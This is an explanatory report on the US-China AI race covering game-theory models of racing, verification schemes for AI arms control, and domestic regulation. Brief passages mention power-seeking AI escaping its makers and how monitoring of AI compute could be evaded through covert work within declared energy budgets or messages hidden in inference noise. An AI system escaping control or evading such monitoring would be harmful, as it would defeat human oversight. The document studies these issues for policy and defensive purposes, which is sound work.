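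When p is 12%, each country does best by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the rival races, a country loses 9 by holding back and 12 by racing too, so neither side needs to trust the other.

With these payoffs, racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if q is below 2%. Joining a rival's race is worthwhile only if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of disaster. The second comparison depends on the danger a country adds, not the total. If A believed that B's race carried a 40% chance of disaster, and that a shared race would raise this to 44%, A would still do slightly better by racing. A government can therefore believe AI is extremely dangerous and race anyway, because it expects most of the danger to come from its rival.

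Nobody knows the values of q and p. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI threatens human survival or that it does not. Because the evidence is inconclusive, which game the governments are playing depends on what their leaders believe about the risk, and those beliefs may differ. If A's leaders believe the values are 1% and 3% while B's believe they are 4% and 6%, A will race regardless, and B will race once it realises this. Since one optimistic government is enough to start a race, evidence about accidents would stop it only by convincing both governments.

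### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus their hostility to the losers. Hostility runs from 0, when the losers don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

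In the model's case of two fully hostile teams, skill ranges from 0 to 2, so it can count for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The model gives a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows either team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both skill levels.

A team that knows nothing about either team's skill expects an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety by one percentage point would raise that chance by half a point but add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, so it gains nothing. A team that learns it is weak is unlikely to win unless it takes risks, and if both teams are weak, the winner will have taken risks. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, it sets its safety at 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

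The paper's summary states the danger of openness more strongly than its analysis supports. If the teams are half as hostile and skill ranges only up to 0.5, skimping on safety counts for more than talent. The same method then gives a risk of 50% if neither team knows either's skill, 78% if each knows only its own and 67% if each knows both. Complete ignorance is still safest, but companies that publish their test scores can't choose it. Their practical choice is between more and less openness, and more is sometimes safer.

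In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model how states' knowledge of each other's abilities affects the risk of a race. States that learn about each other's abilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop most of their precautions. In their model, public knowledge of abilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Openness about AI progress, which Sarah Kreps hopes would steady relations, should therefore help governments that see AI as a long contest, but it could frighten governments that expect the winner to take everything.

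In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Reducing hostility, which governments can work on, always makes it safer.

### The risks a laggard will take

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two competing states that learn about a new technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying more power improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. The model assumes that both would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

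Safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low hostility, both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20%, both hold off until one of them understands the technology better. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because it would lead states to use a technology they had been afraid to use. Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who may already be using their riskiest versions.

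The model also suggests that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level. A state with no hope of winning gives up, and a state that has drawn level can compete without reckless shortcuts. But a state that is behind may cut corners if it hates to lose and could still win that way. The leader may then rush as well, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

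If Beijing came to see AI as a race it must not lose, its lag of about half a year would make it a capable laggard. American chip controls might then hold China back far enough to make it desperate but not far enough to make it give up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against drawing general conclusions about whether outsiders should widen or narrow such gaps. Hostility is the only factor they study that works in a single direction, and more of it never makes the race safer.

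Rivals might also end the race by trading technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain resembles the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that forgo nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, however, it works only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes.

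### Is superintelligence a stag hunt?

American advocates of a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept these assumptions and argue that both count against the project.

If both are true, a rival has strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control would also be more dangerous than usual, because an AI able to overwhelm every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped them. It would probably have to improve very fast to gain such a lead before others caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controllable system would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency,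 so an American victory might destroy the democracy that Americans had raced to defend.

If Chinese spies could steal the work, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, China would keep pace. Otherwise, it would have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state would rather that nobody built it, and would race only if it expected the other to. Because neither wants to cheat, inspections can be imperfect as long as they make each side confident enough that the other isn't building it.

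How confident each side must be that the other will hold back depends on how much a country loses if it trusts wrongly. In the worked example 60% was enough, because the loss from falling behind was only 5. If a rival's decisive advantage meant a loss of 50, half as large as the loss from a disaster for everyone, each side would need to be 96% sure of the other, with q still at 4% and p at 6%. Katzke and Futerman argue that a shared race would be nearly as bad as defeat. If it carried a 50% chance of disaster, the required confidence would fall to 67%. Their case for imperfect inspection therefore depends on leaders fearing a shared race almost as much as defeat.

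Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that a government might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose Washington saw a 10% chance of losing control if it went ahead, and a 20% chance that China would build superintelligence if it did not, which would be just as bad for the United States. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned differently when scientists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he said, than risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to be so selfless. Their argument requires only that both governments prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and that each believes this of the other.

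### How the real race differs

The models treat a country as one person making one choice, but the Commerce Department and members of Congress disagreed over the H200 sales, as did Chinese companies and Beijing. Companies also shape what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. A government's view of its rival, which decides the outcome of a stag hunt, may therefore come partly from companies that profit from fear of that rival.

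Companies also race against one another, and they would bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a company counted only a tenth of the damage, because the rest would fall on other people. With q at 4% and p at 6%, it would get 4.6 by racing alone and 3 if both it and its competitor held back. If its competitor raced, the company would lose 0.6 by racing too and 5.4 by holding back. So two governments could be in a stag hunt while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. This helps explain why heads of AI companies who call for a slower pace want competitors to slow down too. A government could change the companies' calculation through liability or regulation, but Washington and Beijing have no authority above them that could do the same.

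AI also brings money and military advantages over many years, so rivals have time to punish each other for cheating. Suppose the two countries replayed the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each held back until the other raced, then raced for good. A country that cheated would get 4 instead of 3 in the first year and −3 instead of 3 in every later year. Restraint would be worthwhile for any country that valued next year at least a seventh as much as this one. This works only if cheating is visible and the country that was cheated can still respond, so a government that expects one side to win everything has no reason to hold back for the sake of later rounds. Cooperation is easier to sustain in a long contest to apply AI across the economy, which is closer to China's stated aims.

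Finally, rivals can copy a leader's work. They can distil its models, steal the model files or hire the engineers who built them. This reduces both the reward for racing and the penalty for falling behind. If copying cut both from 5 to 3 in the worked example, the prisoner's dilemma with q at 1% and p at 3% would become a stag hunt, since racing while the other holds back would bring 2 and joint restraint 3. Copying would also shorten any lead that a country had planned to use for safety work.

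### The case for racing

The strongest argument for racing is that one country's restraint does not stop the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they dispute it. If AGI could do most human work, a country that had it could speed up its research, economy and weapons industry together. That might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. An authoritarian government with that power could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

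Supporters of racing can accept that AI is dangerous. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down near the end, when the danger was greatest, and devote more effort to making AI safe. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still finish first, which a two-month lead would not allow. He also expected the leader to use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules.

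Supporters can add that researchers learn to control advanced AI partly by studying it. Methods that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one, and future systems may do much of the safety research. A long pause might therefore produce little progress on safety, and it would also delay medical advances and economic growth.

This argument is worth taking seriously, especially the point about time. If China is certain to race and would misuse its victory, holding back weakens America without removing the danger of an accident. Even someone who thinks the chance of disaster is high might then prefer that the more careful country lead.

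### The reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide. Developers who test a model for dangerous abilities gain little from the results unless they can stop when the tests go badly, and a race makes stopping harder. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. If it doubled the pace of development, they would have half as long before the next generation arrived. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American government would use its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration talks of dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals.

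An obedient AI wouldn't solve everything either. Its owner could use it to seize power, or other states could attack to stop its development. Rapid change could overwhelm institutions one after another, and people could gradually hand over decisions to machines until they could no longer take them back. Laws, diplomacy and public debate have to deal with these dangers, and faster computers don't speed them up. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

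Winning the race may also bring less advantage than supporters expect. Being one generation ahead may not allow a country to dominate another, even if being 15 generations ahead would. Leads of that size are hard to keep when a determined state can steal models. In 2025, observers generally rated AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by the best-equipped states. AI that rapidly improved itself might create a larger lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a country that lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate others.

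Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a shared race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of a shared race to 1 because of the extra dangers, and of racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In their table, however, racing still never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races, so these payoffs alone are not enough to support their argument.

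The more important claim is that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Racing deepens the security dilemma and may convince the other side that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no AGI race under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models and engineers still moved between countries. A country that holds back can also offer to cooperate on safety research and preventing misuse, or threaten sanctions if its rival breaks an agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung worked on both that paper and Rendall's, so these sources are not entirely independent.

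Unilateral restraint has a mixed record. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted to stop, announced similar cuts eight days later. But after Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the Soviet Union saw a chance to get ahead unseen. It signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme.

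Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and the public evidence about China gives them some support. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect Beijing to sign limits and ignore them, would reply that the United States cannot safely count on China to hold back. A government that accepts Dodge and Hochberg's view will race even if it would prefer that both countries stopped, unless it can find a way to check what its rival is doing.

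## Why is commercial AI hard to bring under arms control?

A government that expects its rival to cheat can ask for inspections, but inspectors see more than what they came to check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government could live with. Each extra visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

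### Catching cheats and keeping secrets

Some technologies make this bargain much harder than others, and dual use alone cannot explain why. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control agreement limits something that also has a civilian use, but states have limited warships and failed to limit cyber weapons. They trace much of the difference to distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and integration, or how deeply a technology is embedded in both military and civilian activity.

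Distinguishability is how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones. It is high when the two look different, come from different factories and operate in different places, and when converting one into the other takes a long time. A battleship, for example, has heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Because the owner may legally run such a plant, satellite pictures of it can't show whether it is being used for weapons, so inspectors have to go inside, perhaps repeatedly.

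Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns by accident. If a treaty banned armed drones, inspectors checking a civilian drone factory could also learn how the company builds its power systems, which a competitor would like to know, and how many drones the country could produce in a war. Inspectors would learn much less by accident at a nuclear plant, because it is separate from the rest of the economy and reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

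Low distinguishability therefore makes intrusive inspection necessary, while high integration makes such inspection more likely to expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies into four groups by these two traits. The last column shows the number of cases in their data in which states reached some kind of agreement.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Main obstacle | Example | Cases with an agreement |
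|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Neither is serious | Long-range missiles after 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Low | Low | Detecting cheats | Nuclear technology | 3 of 6 |
| High | High | Protecting secrets | Warships | 16 of 16 |
| Low | High | Both | Satellites after 1970 | 1 of 5 |

Long-range rockets show how a change in technology can make a treaty possible. When Washington proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. The Americans asked to inspect both space and missile facilities, Moscow refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in hardened silos and launched spacecraft on larger rockets from well-known centres. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles. Better satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American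 intelligence estimate that attributed the new confidence to physical differences between the rockets.

Satellites became harder to bring under arms control over time. In 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for inspection, because few satellites existed and American officials thought they could recognise an armed one. During the 1970s, with the arrival of space stations, civilian spacecraft began to approach and dock with other craft routinely, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. By then armies and companies both depended on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks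 failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations cannot fully explain this failure, because in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their shorter-range missiles.

States accepted inspectors in nuclear plants because inspections revealed little besides whether a country was complying. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would make an attack less likely by assuring Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The naval treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships, needed no inspectors because spies could judge from the shipyards whether a country was obeying the limits.

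### How strong is the evidence?

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have made into a weapon, or into a vehicle that carries weapons, since the industrial revolution. They drew on earlier catalogues of military and economic inventions and checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The list has 24 technologies, but five of them, including rockets and satellites, changed so much that each counts as two cases, for a total of 29 cases.

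States reached some agreement in all 18 cases where outsiders could easily tell military from civilian uses, but in only four of the 11 where they could not. Integration seems to matter less, since it made agreement rarer only among technologies whose uses were hard to tell apart, a group of just 11 cases.

The same two scholars graded the technologies and judged whether each case supported their theory, so their coding could be biased toward it. The agreements in their data range from detailed treaties to terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, although their data include no attempt to negotiate one. They did not measure political causes, which they treat as a separate influence.

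The 24 technologies include neither AI nor computer chips, because the list covers only weapons and the things that carry them. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe write that semiconductors and high-performance computers would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They add that no government has seriously considered a treaty to limit either, partly because mutual restraint would have brought little benefit. They are therefore extrapolating from weapons to a different kind of technology when they forecast that attempts to control military AI face "insurmountable challenges".

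### Where AI belongs

The forecast also treats AI as a single thing, but some parts are harder to control than others. A trained model is the hardest. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that looks the same whether a bank or an army uses it, and copying it costs almost nothing. The applications that companies build around a model are easier to identify. A targeting program has to receive pictures from drones or satellites and pass its results to people who fire weapons, so an expert who could examine it would soon know what it was for. But it belongs to the most secret part of an army, which would not let a rival's experts examine it.

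Chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies, so officials can count them. But they cannot tell from a chip what it will calculate, and hospitals, banks and weapons laboratories all want the same ones. Large data centres are even easier to find because they stay in one place, draw a great deal of electricity and need cooling. Daley places them between missile silos, which satellites can watch, and biology laboratories, which look the same whatever they make. An outsider can see that a data centre is running AI but not whether the use is commercial, intelligence or military, and one cluster may serve all three.

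The remaining layer that inspectors could check is the people who build AI. Engineers use the same skills on civilian and military systems, so a list of employees is weak evidence of military work. However, a secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might reveal it. Engineers also know their employers' commercial secrets, so interviewing them poses a risk to honest companies too.

### One model, three customers

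A company could sell the same language model to an insurer that uses it to draft letters, an intelligence agency that uses it to summarise intercepted messages, and an army that uses it to rank possible targets. If a treaty banned only the targeting, an inspector would have to check how the model was used, because all three customers would have the same one.

From outside, an inspector can see buildings and power lines. Inside, the inspector can count the chips and compare the model files, which will be identical at all three customers' sites. Testing the model would show that it can rank targets, but so can most capable language models. Measuring each chip's electricity use might show that it is answering questions and not training a new model, but all three customers use their chips this way.

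The evidence of how an AI model is used is in the text that goes in and out of it. An inspector would have to read an insurer's letters to sick customers, or an intelligence agency's intercepts, which would reveal whose messages the agency can read. Even then the text may be ambiguous, because an analyst writing a report and an officer planning a strike could both ask for a list of vehicles seen near a bridge, ranked by importance. An army could also stop using the model for targeting during the inspection and resume an hour later by typing a different instruction.

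The inspector would have better evidence if the army had trained its copy further on pictures of tanks and missile launchers, because that training leaves a different set of weights and a telltale dataset. But the training can take few chips, and the army could do it on its own classified network, which the inspector might not know about.

Inspectors had a similar problem separating military from commercial production in Germany after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both kinds of goods, and Germany argued that it needed the machines to pay reparations. The firm Rheinmetall produced artillery by passing it off as railway work. Those inspectors represented the victors and had access to the factories, whereas the United States and China would have to negotiate for every visit.

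### Starting from compute

Because models are so hard to check, most proposals begin with compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for verifying work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they run on them. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work took place and obeyed the rules, that the clusters did nothing else, and that no hidden clusters existed. A cheater could exploit one weak check even if the others worked perfectly.

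If each side declared its data centres, the other would know roughly how much AI it could train. Satellites could confirm the larger sites, but a hidden data centre could be hard to find among other industrial buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips instead, because searching for hidden data centres looks unpromising.

A register could track each new chip from the factory, but it would miss chips made before it began and chips that a country made secretly for its own use. Smuggling is another problem. The Center for a New American Security's middle estimate is that smugglers brought enough chips into China in 2024 to fill 68 clusters of the size DeepSeek used to train V3. Counting chips also shows only what their owner could do with them, not what the owner actually does.

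Records kept by the chips would reveal much more. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which could log the chip's work and sign the log so that any change would be detectable. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could run an inspector's test on a company's secret model and release only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial with Anthropic. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and older chips might need replacing. Each government would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Chinese regulators, who suspected a backdoor in the H20, are unlikely to welcome American chips that report on their users.

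Monitoring devices outside the chips avoid some of that distrust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. The taps would store only a short code computed from the data. An auditor could later demand the original data for a sample, check that they matched the code and test them in a secure facility. The system would need no chip that both sides trust, but it is still only a design. A demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

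Electricity meters are simpler and work well under good conditions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a program reading the current supplied to a chip could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models that were new to it. Deliberate deception is harder to catch. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work, because the energy a calculation takes depends on things the meter cannot show, such as how many digits the chip uses. Suppose a declared job could legitimately take anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy. An operator could do it with 80, use the other 20 for secret work and still report a believable total.

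The gap narrows considerably when inspectors can re-run the declared work, which lets them measure what it requires and check that it took place. But AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, so two honest runs can give slightly different answers. A cheater could blame these differences for a false result or hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce a model's answers exactly with little loss of speed.

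The most demanding plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025. It combines continuous inspection of chip use at declared clusters with power and network measurements. If inspectors could not verify that chips were following the rules, the owner would have to switch them off. This would close many gaps, but each shutdown would also stop ordinary business on those chips.

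By late 2026 the technical verification methods were mostly designs and laboratory experiments. Baker and colleagues judge that cheats could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until engineers make substantial progress. Interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary spying need much less preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

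### What would escape

Even perfect monitoring of large clusters would miss much of the AI that armies want to use. DeepSeek reported training V3 in about two months, on a cluster near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues would cover. The trained model is about 700 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H200s. An army could download an open-weight model, or obtain a copy of another model, and use it in a command post without appearing in a register.

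Small models are also hard to control because they need little computing power. Recognising a vehicle in a photograph takes far less than writing an essay, and Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They see some benefit in leaving such systems alone, since checking small computers would intrude on ordinary users.

The threshold would also become less effective over time. As chips and methods improve, training runs below the limit can produce models that once required runs above it. Models can also improve after training by spending more computation on each answer. Daley supports monitoring large training runs for early warning but does not regard computing power as a permanent measure of capability. He adds that the checks must work during training, because a government gets no warning if it learns of a forbidden model only after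 its owner has copied it.

Compute monitoring is therefore much better suited to an agreement on who may train the most powerful future models than to one on how armies use the models they already have. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement of the first kind, in which both countries would hold back from superintelligence. Breaking it would take an enormous and visible industrial effort, unless algorithms became far more efficient.

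Better monitoring tools might still make agreement harder. Daley points out that an analyst with a powerful AI could combine harmless-looking records of chip use with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory would finish its next model. A government that foresaw this would hand over fewer records, leaving the other side with more doubts. Politicians who opposed the agreement could use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. Daley proposes monitoring that reveals almost nothing except whether the inspected side has complied. The inspected side would be able to verify this limit. He admits that nobody knows whether a determined state could get around it.

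### The nuclear and biological precedents

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could take physical measurements. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives this example and notes that no comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers do not yet have a method that all experts would accept for identifying a model's dangerous abilities from its weights.

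Chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make, so advocates of compute monitoring compare the two, but the comparison holds only in part. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to publishing a model's weights. A model also needs training only once, while uranium has to be enriched again for each new bomb. Even with uranium, declarations were not enough. Inspectors who visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s missed its secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War of 1991.

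Biological weapons look like the closer match to commercial AI. Brewers, vaccine makers and weapons scientists can all use the same fermenters, and a few vials are enough to start a culture. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and company secrets at risk.

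There is good evidence that politics contributed to the failure of the talks on biological weapons inspections. Daley's list of reasons includes disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The history of chemical weapons also suggests that politics mattered. Vaynman and Volpe grade chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as having military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, a narrow role in armies and a wide one in industry. Yet states agreed to intrusive inspections for chemical weapons in 1993. American chemical companies had helped to design those inspections and obtained limits that protected their trade secrets, while American drug companies lobbied against routine visits to their plants.

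The technologies differ in ways that the grades don't capture, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but only a little of a germ that multiplies. Still, the contrast shows that the difficulty of controlling a technology does not alone determine whether arms control succeeds. The American objections of 2001 were about disclosure, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict, but politicians decided that the secrets were worth more than the inspections. If the theory is right about AI, much may depend on whether AI companies behave like the chemical firms or the drug firms.

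Another group of critics thinks arms control is the wrong model altogether. Several scholars Hatz reviews argue that the nuclear analogy misleads because AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but giving up capable AI models would affect offices, hospitals and factories. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and no event has frightened governments about it as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Hatz replies that a failed comparison can be instructive. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and Beijing could say the same of a system that policed mostly American chips.

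Critics of AI arms control are right that a treaty covering every use of AI would be impractical, as it would be for electricity. Their argument is weaker against a treaty limited to the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

For everything else, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit conduct rather than technology. This works when the forbidden act has visible effects. A government can tell that an attack has shut down a hospital without inspecting a rival's computers, though it can respond only after the damage. But a rival could break a promise to leave targeting to people without anyone outside its army knowing, because a bomb does the same damage whether an officer or a language model chose the target.

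## Does the rivalry stop governments from regulating AI companies?

A government can inspect the AI companies on its own soil without a treaty or its rival's permission. It can order them to test their models, report accidents and hold back products that fail. But American politicians and companies often argue that strict rules at home would help China win the race. Critics reply that without strict rules, everyone, including Americans, is exposed to products that nobody has checked.

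### How a race could undo regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Once officials describe AI as a race, any rule that delays a developer seems to help the rival. Choosing among reasonable policies becomes a test of patriotism, so lawmakers drop the rule or make it voluntary. The rival government reasons in much the same way, and international talks produce little. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety that committed them to little more than meeting again.

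The plan is to win the race first and regulate later. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes the three assumptions it depends on: that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that the lead adds more to national security than the unregulated products take away.

He argues that leads in AI don't last long because knowledge spreads quickly. Companies publish their models, researchers change employers, and the cost of matching an old model falls steeply. On the voting site Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. A country that gives up safety rules for such a lead accepts lasting dangers for a few months' advantage.

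Unregulated AI products could also harm the country that makes them, and being ahead of China does not protect Americans from any of the harms Abiri describes. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, though rules such as screening orders for synthetic DNA would make this harder. In the long term, he fears AI that nobody can control.

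### The case for speed

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* disputes this view but collects strong statements of it. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the P.R.C. is China). Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between an AI's goals and people's. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to "outrace" China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic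 leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind everywhere.

In September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also said that the United States was "leading China, and all others", and that a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI in check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

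Some supporters of racing think China encourages American calls for restraint. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticises Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, for inviting two Chinese experts on AI governance to a discussion on Capitol Hill. Opponents can easily use a rival's approval of a proposal to attack it, though that approval doesn't make the proposal bad.

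The better argument for speed is that American rules do not bind Chinese companies. If a Chinese developer gives away a comparable model half a year later, an American safety rule protects the public from such models for only half a year. Abiri's evidence that AI spreads quickly supports this argument, because fast spread reduces what one country can achieve by regulation as well as what it can gain by racing. Still, the most capable models are American, so new kinds of accident are likely to happen first in American companies, where American rules would apply.

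Abiri also understates how long the American lead lasts, since broader tests than Arena's still put Chinese models about half a year behind. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says that lead is widening. A half-year lead that renews itself with each generation of models gives American banks and hospitals time to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, before foreign hackers have an equally good one. But it is far from the unassailable lead after which the United States could safely start to regulate.

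The evidence on how much rules slow companies down is mixed. Abiri cites the "sandbox" in which Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But those firms had applied to take part and passed, so they were probably more promising to begin with. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI. In it, 57% saw clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey asked about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that badly designed rules are expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis of 2008, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

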